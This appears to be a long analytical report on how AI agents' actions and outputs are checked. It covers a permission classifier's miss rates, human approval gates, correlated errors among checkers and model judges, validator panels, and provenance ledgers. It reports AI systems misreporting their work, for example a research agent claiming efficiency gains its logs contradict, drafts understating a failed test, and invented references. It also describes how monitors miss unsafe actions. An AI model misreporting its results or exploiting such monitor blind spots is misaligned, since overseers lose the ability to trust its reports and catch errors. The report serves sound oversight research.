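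Even a low false-alarm rate can make a classifier's blocks hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But if 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a false alarm, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Without knowing how long the sessions were or what the classifier blocked, nobody can tell how many of these blocks prevented harm.

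*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a much higher miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). The researchers gave an agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs and restart services. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe, and Claude Code allowed 115 of the unsafe ones.

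The 81% total includes edits to project files, which the classifier never evaluates. It missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did evaluate. The test covered only actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, in simulated environments, with one model as the agent and the classifier as it stood in April 2026. Ji and colleagues caution that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. These results do not show that the classifier misses 81% of dangerous actions in ordinary use.

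### A person at the gate

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested human approval steps in Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research (HLER), a pipeline that produces social science studies. Models propose questions, criticise methods and write drafts, while fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics. A human investigator must choose the research question before seeing any results, approve the method before seeing the final estimates, and finally approve publication.

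In one run, the agents proposed to measure whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. They would compare rural residents, who could join the scheme, with urban residents, who could not. The comparison is valid only if the two groups had been following parallel trends before the scheme began, and a test in the fixed code showed that they had not. The reviewing models had this result, but early drafts understated it and included attempts to rescue the analysis. After several rounds of review, the failed test became a reason not to publish, and the investigator refused the study.

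A person is useful here even if a program has already found the problem. The test could show that the trends differed, but someone still had to decide whether the remaining evidence justified a claim about cause and effect. The investigator also had the authority to stop the study.

### The HLER experiment

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared 100 runs of HLER with 100 runs of an unconstrained pipeline. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. The unconstrained pipeline had no human gates, and models wrote the code for its data and statistics. Each pipeline ran 25 times on each of four datasets, including the UK Biobank and a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

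Three expert reviewers judged each run on feasibility, identification and consistency, and the majority decided each point. Feasibility meant that the study could be done with the available data, identification that its method could support a credible claim about cause and effect, and consistency that it reported its results accurately.

| | HLER | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed on feasibility | 83% | 37% |
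| Runs that passed on identification | 65% | 31% |
| Runs that passed on consistency | 78% | 29% |
| Runs counted as failures | 16% | 72% |

HLER failed less often on all four datasets. The gap was largest for the Qing registers, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%, and smallest for a survey of older Chinese adults, where it fell from 64% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues suggest the design helps most when a model knows little about the data. The pattern is consistent with this, but 25 runs per group are too few to establish it.

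Invented references and facts were the main defect in 21 failed unconstrained studies but only three failed HLER studies. The fixed code does not write references, so it probably didn't directly cause this drop. The gates may have stopped studies with this defect, or the investigators may have chosen questions that left less room for invention.

### How much of the improvement came from refusals?

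The 16% and the 72% measure different things. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as successful containment if the investigator refused publication because of a flaw. The unconstrained pipeline could not refuse publication, so its flawed studies always counted as failures.

In HLER, 35 of the 100 runs failed the identification criterion, but only 16 runs counted as failures. The reviewers therefore did not find the method credible in at least 19 runs that were not counted as failures, presumably because the investigator had refused them. The paper does not report the total number of refusals.

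A fairer comparison would count every run that failed at least one criterion. The unconstrained pipeline had 72 such runs. HLER had between 35, if every run that failed on feasibility or consistency also failed on identification, and 74, if no run failed on more than one criterion. The HLER figure is probably towards the lower end, because an infeasible study can hardly have a credible method, and the unconstrained pipeline's failures overlapped almost completely. If it was about 35 or 40, the design roughly halved the share of defective studies, which would still be a considerable improvement.

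Refusals can reasonably be counted as successes, because an unpublished flawed study misleads no one and a housing manager who rejects a wrong budget has done his job. The number of sound studies also matters, because a gate that refused everything would have no failures but produce no sound studies. By the same arithmetic, between 26 and 65 HLER runs met all three criteria, compared with 28 unconstrained runs.

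The reviewers were not supposed to know which pipeline had produced a study. But only HLER could produce a record ending in a documented refusal, so such a record may have revealed the pipeline.

### Gates and fixed code separately

HLER uses both human gates and fixed code for data processing, so Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets to separate their effects. They ran 20 studies with both features, 20 with neither, and 20 with each one alone.

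| Share of runs that failed | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Without fixed code | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code and gates both seem to help. Fixed code alone cut the failure rate from 70% to 35%, and this drop does not depend on refusals because neither pipeline had a gate. Adding gates lowered the rate further, but this further drop again includes any studies that the investigator refused.

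Each combination had only 20 runs, so the 20% and 35% failure rates represent four and seven failures. Pooling the groups gives a clearer comparison. Failures occurred in 11 of 40 runs with fixed code and 23 of 40 without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.01, Fisher's exact test). They occurred in 13 of 40 runs with human gates and 21 of 40 without them, a difference that chance could more easily explain (*p* ≈ 0.11). The experiment therefore supports fixed code more strongly than human gates, despite the paper's title.

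Removing both components raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, more than the 40-point sum of their separate effects. This could mean that each makes the other more useful, for example because investigators judge a study better when they can trust its calculations. Zhu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and the ten-point difference is only two runs in 20.

The paper also derives a formula for how a researcher should divide attention between the gates and general oversight of the pipeline. The formula assumes, among other relationships, that the burden of coordinating the work falls exponentially as attention at the gate increases. The experiment did not test these assumptions.

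Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the investigators spent at each gate, what they examined or whether different investigators would have agreed. The gates mainly take up investigators' time, so without a record of that time the results can't show whether the gates were worth using. The results also can't show whether the gates would keep working after an investigator had approved hundreds of good studies.

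## When does a further check add protection?

A further check adds protection only if it catches errors that the earlier checks miss. A mediocre checker that looks at something different can therefore add more than a good one that misses the same errors as the first. Separately written programs, pairs of people and different language models all seem to share more errors than they would if they failed independently. The benefit of a second check still varies widely. In one experiment with programs, it would have exposed about 98% of failures, while in another experiment, a second person made no detectable difference.

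### The chance that an error passes two checkers

Suppose a program checks the housing association's report before the manager does. The program misses 20% of errors and the manager misses 50%. If their misses are independent, the manager misses half of the 20% that reach him, so 10% of errors get past both checks. For two independent checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of errors that gets past both is *p*₁ × *p*₂.

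To allow for shared errors, let *M*₁ be 1 when the program misses an error and 0 when it catches it, and define *M*₂ in the same way for the manager. An error escapes when both are 1, so the share that escapes is the average of *M*₁ × *M*₂. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂).

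The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the program misses 20% of errors and the manager misses 50%, the square root is 0.2. With a *ρ* of 0.3, the share of errors that escapes both is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 16%. The manager still misses half of all errors, but he misses four in five of those that got past the program. Adding him stops 4% of all errors, instead of the 10% he would stop if their misses were independent.

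At a correlation of 0.5, the highest these two miss rates allow, he misses everything the program misses, so his check adds nothing. With a negative correlation, each would tend to catch what the other misses, and at −0.5 they would together catch every error.

A more accurate checker can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose the association could replace the manager with a model that misses only 30% of errors, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the program's. About 13% of errors would escape both checks, compared with 10% for a manager who misses half of them independently. A checker's added protection depends on how many of the errors missed by the existing checks it catches.

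### Errors that every checker misses

A further check adds little protection when most of the remaining errors are invisible to every checker. If three checkers each missed 20% of errors independently, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, would get past all three. But suppose 15% of all errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because the evidence that would reveal them never entered the pipeline, and each checker independently misses another 5% of all errors. One checker then lets through 20% of errors, two let through 15.3%, and three let through just over 15%. Adding ten more of the same kind would not get the figure below 15%.

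These calculations assume that any one checker can stop the work. If the majority decides, an error escapes whenever at least two of the three checkers miss it, which happens 10.4% of the time even if their misses are independent. But majority voting causes fewer false alarms. If each checker independently rejects 5% of sound work, a majority rejects less than 1% of it, while letting any checker stop the work rejects about 14%.

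### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program to the same specification, and a voter picks the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the cost of writing several versions was a major obstacle, but models have made extra versions cheap and people are experimenting with the idea again.

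The best-known test is by Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

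The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed.

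About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these faults. One possible explanation they suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the student programmers named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult.

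Two checkers can miss the same errors without any contact between them, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each checker misses 5% of easy errors and 35% of hard ones, and half the errors are hard. Each then misses 20% overall. Even if they work separately, 6.25% of errors escape both, rather than 4% (20% of 20%), because both tend to miss the hard errors.

A second program would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and that two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. If failures were independent, the second figure would be 0.4, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36. But when the first program failed, a second would still have given the right answer about 98% of the time, though someone would then have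 had to work out which of the two was right.

Knight and Leveson similarly concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. But agents make mistakes often enough for a test to be practical. If an organisation planted 100 errors, three independent checkers that each miss 20% would let through about one, while checkers with the 15% blind spot would let through about 15. However, the planted errors would have to include the kind that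 every checker misses, and nobody may have thought of those.

### Two people instead of one

Adding a person may help less than adding a program did. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), an aviation psychology experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the automation had not reported, or to follow an incorrect automated instruction that other information contradicted.

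If a two-person crew misses as many problems as one person alone, the formula implies a correlation of 1 between their misses. The two might have missed the same things, but each might instead have checked less because the other was there. For example, if one person alone misses 40% of problems, two people who each miss 63% independently will also miss about 40% between them. The crew's miss rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened. This matters because different evidence would help with shared errors but not with reduced effort.

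Training about automation bias reduced mistakes where people followed a wrong instruction, but not those where they missed a problem because the system gave no warning. The £8,200 figure is closer to the latter, since it reached the manager without a warning.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many pipelines have one model check another, often on the assumption that different models have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions. Their data included answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options,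 they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match, while *ρ* depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question, so the percentages should not be used as *ρ* in the formula. The comparison with random choice also exaggerates the similarity between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to almost anyone. Matching wrong answers are still a problem for a checker that answers the question itself and compares results, because it will pass any wrong answer that matches its own.

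Choosing a model from another company seems to help only a little. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, as this agreement rose by more than 5 points with each standard deviation of improvement in one model's accuracy. A company name can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

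Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what such overlap does to a model that judges other models' work. They measured similarity as

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means that two models are no more alike than their accuracies would produce by chance. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

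In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a large Llama model. The small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, while the Llama model had scored 51%.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern a few months later with judges that compared other models' answers with their own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that mistake as correct, so the overrating needn't involve any preference for a related model's style. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they got wrong.

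Both studies are correlational and measure similarity with multiple-choice tests, so they are weaker evidence of how often two models would overlook the same mistake in a long report. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as capability increased. If that trend has continued, current models' mistakes overlap more. An organisation that upgrades its checker may then miss fewer mistakes overall, while the checker's errors become more correlated with those of the model it checks.

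### Where shared errors come from

The model is only one source of shared errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checker can share an agent's blind spots if it has the same model, context, retrieved evidence or objective. A person can pick up the same blind spots from a summary the agent wrote.

When the checker is the same model as the agent, a fresh run may avoid a random error but will tend to repeat any error the model makes consistently. A different model may avoid some of these consistent errors, although the overlap Kim and colleagues measured between models' errors limits the benefit.

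If the search agent's instructions leave out a detail, copying them into the checker's prompt repeats the omission, and both can make the same mistake even if they run on quite different models. For example, if both prompts refer to the "cost per home" without specifying houses or flats, neither model is prompted to check which type of home the figure covers.

A checker that relies on the same documents as the agents it checks can miss errors or gaps in those documents. If the search agent found an outdated survey, a checker that compared the report with that survey would confirm the outdated price. To catch the error, the checker would need to run its own search, or at least look up the survey's date.

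An agent under review can present its own mistakes as facts when it writes the summary, as the search agent did with the £8,200 price in its notes. Replacing the manager with an expert or a stronger model would help only if the new checker happened to doubt the price.

Two checkers with separate evidence can still miss an error because neither was assigned to look for it. If the agent's task is to answer the manager's question and the checker's is to confirm that the report answers it, neither is looking for reasons not to sign the contract. The model judges in Mei and Douglas's mathematics project passed a false formula for a similar reason.

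Changing the model is often the easiest of these remedies, because it may take only a new setting. For the boiler report, though, giving the same model the survey's table would probably help more than switching models.

### Whether to show the checker the agent's reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal a fault that isn't visible in its action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that must free space on a nearly full backup disk. It finds a folder named "active", assumes this means the backups inside are still being prepared, and decides to delete them. But the folder holds the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The delete command looks like ordinary housekeeping, but a checker that read the reasoning would see which assumption to test.

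The same reasoning could also persuade the checker. A checker without another source may accept a plausible explanation such as "These are unfinished backups, so deleting them is safe." Anthropic's permission classifier did worse when given the agent's explanations and tool results, but the company reported only their combined effect, so the result doesn't show how much harm the explanations did by themselves. The validators in He and Yu's own system read the agent's rationale, but their evaluation did not include a version without it.

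One possible compromise is to have the checker record a verdict from the evidence before it reads the reasoning, and then allow it to change a pass into a failure but not the reverse. The checker could then use the reasoning to find faults but not to withdraw an objection. This would leave some false alarms that a good explanation would have cleared up, and a person might have to deal with those. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement, so a designer should compare it with a checker that never sees the reasoning.

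### How often an independent checker is visible

Public descriptions of agents seldom show that a checker is independent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artefacts, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Independence was clearly present in four, partial in 36, unclear in 20, absent in two and not applicable in one. By contrast, 40 clearly showed which tools or outside systems the agent used, and 37 clearly showed records of what it did.

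Independence counted as clearly present only if there was explicit evidence that the checker was separate from the component that produced the action, or that it used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically qualify. Independence was "partial" if the artefact mentioned a check but did not fully specify its role. Many artefacts in this group described reviewers, critics or tests without explaining what evidence these checkers received.

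One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no measure of whether a second coder would have agreed. This matters most at the boundary between "partial" and "present", where a more generous coder might have classified several cases differently. Shi and DiFranzo also chose artefacts with enough detail to examine, so the sample doesn't represent agents in general. The figure of four out of 63 reflects only public information, and some of these systems may have independent checks that their developers never described.

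*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of AI systems for scientific research, found a similar pattern. It coded 24 systems that could be run, 22 of them from the era of language models. None of the 22 demonstrated an externally validated check inside its research loop. Of the nine systems that ran a closed loop, seven only did mechanical re-runs. The only one with external validation predated language-model agents and tested its predictions against physical measurements. These judgements are also uncertain, because coders agreed less about a system's degree of autonomy than about simpler matters such as whether its code was public.

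### Voting by different models

He and Yu propose a panel of varied models that votes before an agent can change cloud infrastructure, the rented computers and databases on which an organisation runs its software. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and can read parts of the system's current state but cannot change anything. It votes to approve or reject, and the system attaches a confidence score *c* based partly on the validator's record and a weight *w* for its authority in that field. A change can pass only if

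Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≥ *τ*(*R*),

where the sum covers the validators that approved it and *R* is a score for the damage the change could do. The score depends on factors such as how many resources the change affects and whether anyone can reverse it, and it rises when evidence is missing or out of date. A higher *R* raises the threshold *τ* and lowers the correlation allowed between any two members of the panel. Validators in critical roles can also veto a change. Panels had two, four or seven members, depending on the risk.

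He and Yu tested the design on 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes that they had not used to calibrate it, running each one five times:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The varied panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Copies of a single model did no better than an agent reviewing its own work, as one would expect if the copies shared nearly all their errors. Both different roles and different models seemed to matter. When He and Yu replaced the specialised roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% and rejections of safe changes to 15.1%. Removing only the vetoes raised unsafe approvals to 3.7%.

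However, the comparison with 18.5% doesn't isolate the benefit of voting, because the varied panel differed in several ways from the agent in that row, which was reviewing its own proposal. A single strong model that had not proposed the change might have achieved much of the improvement. The panel of copies is not a clean comparison either, because it used only a compact model, while the varied panel could also use larger ones. The copies' poor result may reflect a weak model as well as shared errors.

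The changes were also synthetic. He and Yu generated them from templates, partly based on public incidents, and wrote the rules that decided which were unsafe. The calibration cases came from the same collection, so the validators' weights may suit these templates better than they suit real work. Running each scenario five times adds little variety, and 120 unsafe scenarios can't establish a 0.3% failure rate for the much wider range of changes in a real organisation.

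He and Yu also simulated stronger correlations between the validators' errors. Unsafe approvals by the varied panel rose from 0.1% at a correlation of 0 to 0.8% at 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. This suggests that the voting rule tolerates moderate correlation. But the simulation resampled existing votes to produce each correlation, so it can't show how correlated the validators' errors would be on new kinds of change. He and Yu acknowledge that pairwise correlations may also fail to capture failures that affect three or more validators together, such as the 15% of errors that every validator misses.

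Neither time nor price would rule the method out for occasional high-stakes decisions. The median check took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, and even the large panels cost about eight cents per check. A more informative test would give the panel and one capable outside reviewer the same real changes and evidence.

That evidence would still need to come from a source other than the agent. In He and Yu's design, trusted software fetches the system's current state for the validators, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

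## What does a provenance chain record, and does it help reviewers find errors?

A provenance chain links each claim to its evidence, so it can expose a mistake that is invisible in the finished report, such as a price for flats that an agent applied to houses. Systems that check these links as they write also seem to invent fewer references and misreport fewer results. The evidence that the record helps people find errors is weaker. In one small experiment, reviewers with a better-organised record found errors faster but did not find more, and they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

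### The steps in the record

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the history of a piece of information with three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a document, a table or a number. An activity, such as a search or a calculation, uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or an AI model, is responsible for an activity, so the housing manager and the survey's publisher are both agents.

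In these terms, the chain behind the £11.5 million looks like this:

| Step | Activity | PROV agent | Entity produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Publishing the survey | Survey's publisher | Table with £12,500 for a house and £8,200 for a flat |
| Retrieval | Finding and saving the table | Search agent | Dated copy of the table |
| Transformation | Taking notes | Search agent | "Median cost per home: £8,200" |
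| Transformation | Multiplying by 1,400 | Analysis agent | £11,480,000 |
| Claim | Writing the paragraph | Writing agent | "Replacing the boilers would cost about £11.5 million" |

The error is visible in the link between the saved table and the note, because the table has "flat" where the note has "home". Every later link is sound, so a manager who checked only the last two steps would miss it.

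The link is useful only if the record keeps enough of the source to show what the number refers to. If it holds just the survey's web address, the manager has to find the right table himself. A record that holds the figure without its row label will seem to confirm the mistake, and so will a program that searches the survey for "8,200".

The record should also include each step's input and output, not just the agent's description of the step, because an agent that drops a word by accident can't be expected to report it.

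PROV describes how something came about, not whether it is true. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such a history shows what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. They propose a graph for research agents that adds this information. It links sources, reasoning steps and claims, and each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". "Supports" links also have a strength between 0 and 1.

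### A complete, unaltered record can still be wrong

A good record has three separate properties. It is complete if it includes every step and piece of evidence that affected the claim, unaltered if nobody has changed it since, and sound if the evidence supports the claim. If the analysis agent applied a bulk discount without logging it, the record would be incomplete. If someone changed the note to £12,500 after the manager had approved the report, the record would be altered. The actual record behind the boiler report could be complete and unaltered, but it would still be unsound because its evidence does not support the claim.

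"Tamper-proof" logging secures only the second property. A common method gives each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Editing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used in the next entry. This reveals changes but doesn't prevent them, and someone who controls the whole log could hide an edit by recalculating every hash, unless somebody else holds a copy to compare.

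The research ledger in *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes in this way. In one test, it detected all 250 corruptions and raised no false alarms on 25 clean cases. But a ledger like this would preserve an incorrect note, such as "median cost per home: £8,200", just as it would a correct one.

Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system's logs were enough to show that its final report made a false claim, but nobody had compared the two. The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs research projects, was working on a project to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining its accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more calculations and 18% more time. The final report claimed that training had become more efficient. The logs recorded the extra calculations and time, but independent evaluators spent hours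 going through code and logs to work out what had gone wrong.

A good decision also doesn't prove that the record supporting it is good. Canale points out in *The Last Human Gate* (2026) that either can fail without the other. For example, a manager may rightly reject a budget for a reason that turns out to be false.

### Four measures for research agents

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a person could audit an agent's report.

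Provenance coverage is the share of claims that someone can trace all the way back to a source:

coverage = claims with a complete path / all claims.

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support what the report says. For each claim *c* and cited source *s*, a model or a person gives a score *ν*(*c*, *s*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source supports the claim. The citation counts as sound if the score is above a chosen threshold *τ*:

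soundness = citations with *ν*(*c*, *s*) > *τ* / all citations.

Contradiction transparency is the share of disagreements among the agent's sources that the report discloses:

transparency = conflicts reported / conflicts present.

Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and the sources. Rasheed and colleagues argue that verifying a report should take far less effort than producing it, since otherwise readers might as well do the research themselves.

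Suppose the boiler report makes 20 claims, each with a complete path and one citation, and only the unit cost is not supported by its citation. The report scores 100% for coverage and 95% for soundness, although the budget is £6 million too low. An organisation that uses these measures should also report them separately for the few claims on which the decision depends.

Contradiction transparency is harder to use. Someone has to know how many conflicts exist, and the definition counts only those among sources the agent retrieved. An agent that stops after one survey has no conflicts to disclose, so a narrow search can look more transparent than a thorough one.

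The worked example also departs from the definition. Rasheed and colleagues compare an opaque and a transparent answer based on the same four papers, and count two conflicts for the first and one for the second. The number of conflicts among the papers should be the same for both. The example seems to count conflicts between the sources and each answer's claims, so anyone who adopts the measure will have to decide which conflicts to count.

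They suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick estimate of audit effort. This could mislead, because a single link to a 200-page document may take longer to check than five links that each show the relevant sentence. They report no timings of people using such a graph.

### How ScientistOne ties its claims to evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Google that builds links to evidence as it works. The system first retrieves papers from a scholarly database, reads up to 100 of them in full and records each retrieval. Agents then write programs to solve the research problem, and a fixed evaluator scores each program and logs the result.

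Before writing the paper, the system drafts a summary in which every factual claim is tagged with a pointer to specific evidence, such as a line in an experiment log, an entry in a score file or a reference. Ordinary code checks that each tagged item exists and that reported scores match the recorded ones. A model checks for problems that fixed rules can't detect, such as exaggeration or an unfair comparison. The system then rewrites or removes the claims that failed, and repeats the checks until they stop producing improvements.

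It then writes the paper from the checked summary, one section at a time. Paraphrasing and rounding can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier checks the draft again. It compares numbers with the evaluator's logs, descriptions of methods with the experiment logs, and statements about other papers with those papers' abstracts. An abstract often leaves out qualifications in the full paper, so this last check may miss some overstatements.

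The system removes all the tags from the final version, so a reader who receives only the paper cannot follow the chain that the system used to write it.

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research systems on five computing problems. Each system worked on each problem three times, which produced 75 papers. All five systems used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Invented references | Described method matched the code |
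|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

Some of the wrong scores resemble the £8,200. In one run of AI Scientist-v2, the program chosen as the final solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. The higher score was real but belonged to a different version of the program. The writing model had received results from every stage of the project and used a better one. A reviewer who searched the files for 25.39 would have found it, but would have seen the mistake by following a link from the claim to the run it described.

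Meng and colleagues compared whole systems, so their results can't show how much of ScientistOne's advantage came from its evidence chain. AI Scientist-v2 invented no references either, because it also takes them from database results before it writes. Retrieving real papers first may be enough to prevent invented references. Some of the other systems' failures had little to do with evidence. For example, five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed when Meng and colleagues reran them, because the test lacked files they needed. Its three invented references all cited the same real paper under the wrong title.

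Meng and colleagues also audited their own system against a standard they had written, and they had to adapt the competing systems to problems those systems weren't built for. For this reason, they consider the comparison of methods with code unfair to AI Scientist-v2. People checked all the flagged scores and references, but models made the judgements in the last column, and people reviewed only a sample of those judgements.

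ScientistOne's one mismatch was serious. The paper described a solver that used a language model to guide an evolutionary search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The Claim Verifier missed this. It also sometimes passed vague exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which cannot be directly confirmed or refuted from any log.

Its record on numbers looks better. The verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from the 15 papers and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to within 5% of the values in the log lines their tags pointed to. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, and at most four were real mismatches. But this test compares only the numbers, so a sentence giving £8,200 as the cost for a house would pass if its tag pointed to a line that read "flat: £8,200".

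### When the evidence changes

A claim can also go wrong after it has passed every check. If the survey's publisher corrects its table a month later, the housing association's files will still contain a note, a calculation, a paragraph and perhaps a board decision based on the old price. Kumar and colleagues call such items stale, meaning that the recorded basis of a claim is out of date, though the claim itself may still be true.

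Their ledger first applies each change to a private copy of the record. It follows the links from the changed evidence to every claim, decision and sentence that depends on it, and checks the result against a set of consistency rules. It then accepts the whole change or none of it. A document can leave the system only if every statement in it has current support. *EviGraph* (2026) describes a research agent with a similar aim, which keeps its evidence in a graph so that it can find weak links and repair what depends on them.

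A plain list of links isn't enough to decide which claims survive a correction. The boiler budget needs a unit cost and a count of the houses. The unit cost might come from the survey or from a supplier's quotation that gives the same price. Kumar and colleagues represent this with support sets, each of which is sufficient by itself. The budget has two:

- the survey and the count of houses
- the quotation and the count of houses

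If the publisher withdraws the survey, the second set still supports the budget. But if the count of houses was wrong, both sets fail and the budget becomes stale.

Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on artificial projects in which they knew every dependency. Across 815 changes, it identified exactly the claims that had lost their support. A version with simple one-to-one links found only 20.5% of them. The 20.5% figure is weak evidence about real projects, because many of the test cases needed combinations of evidence that simple links can't represent.

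The tests with faulty records are more informative. When the researchers deleted 5% of the links, 17.2% of the statements that should have been blocked got through, and deleting 10% raised this to 24.2%. Losing one link can leave a whole claim unprotected, along with everything that depends on it. Adding false links also did harm, because the ledger counted them as additional support for a claim. With 10% false links, 23.4% of the invalid statements got through.

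The ledger can't detect its own gaps. When the researchers left out real dependencies, the ledger still reported that no invalid statements had escaped, although the share that had escaped equalled the share of dependencies left out. A clean report therefore means only that the system found no problem among the dependencies it had recorded. To find missing dependencies, an organisation would need someone to work out independently what a sample of claims depends on.

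Kumar and colleagues also reproduced the effects of 13 real corrections to scientific software. They leave open how well working agents record their dependencies, which matters most to the ledger's usefulness in practice.

### How "in one small trial" disappears

A qualification can disappear even when no agent makes an obvious mistake. In a hypothetical example, a source states, "In one small trial, heat pumps cut heating bills by 20%." The search agent notes that "a trial found that heat pumps cut bills by 20%". The analysis agent shortens this to "heat pumps cut bills by 20%", and the writing agent tells the board that tenants "will save 20%". Each agent has been asked to be brief and sees only the previous version.

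*The claim that traveled too far*, a page where the publisher Elsevier advertises its research tool, gives a similar example about a building material. A paper reports that an additive may preserve strength, but notes that the sample was small. After three handoffs, the recommendation states that the additive does preserve strength. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But even if each of three careful summaries independently kept a qualification 90% of the time, the qualification would reach the final report only 73% of the time.

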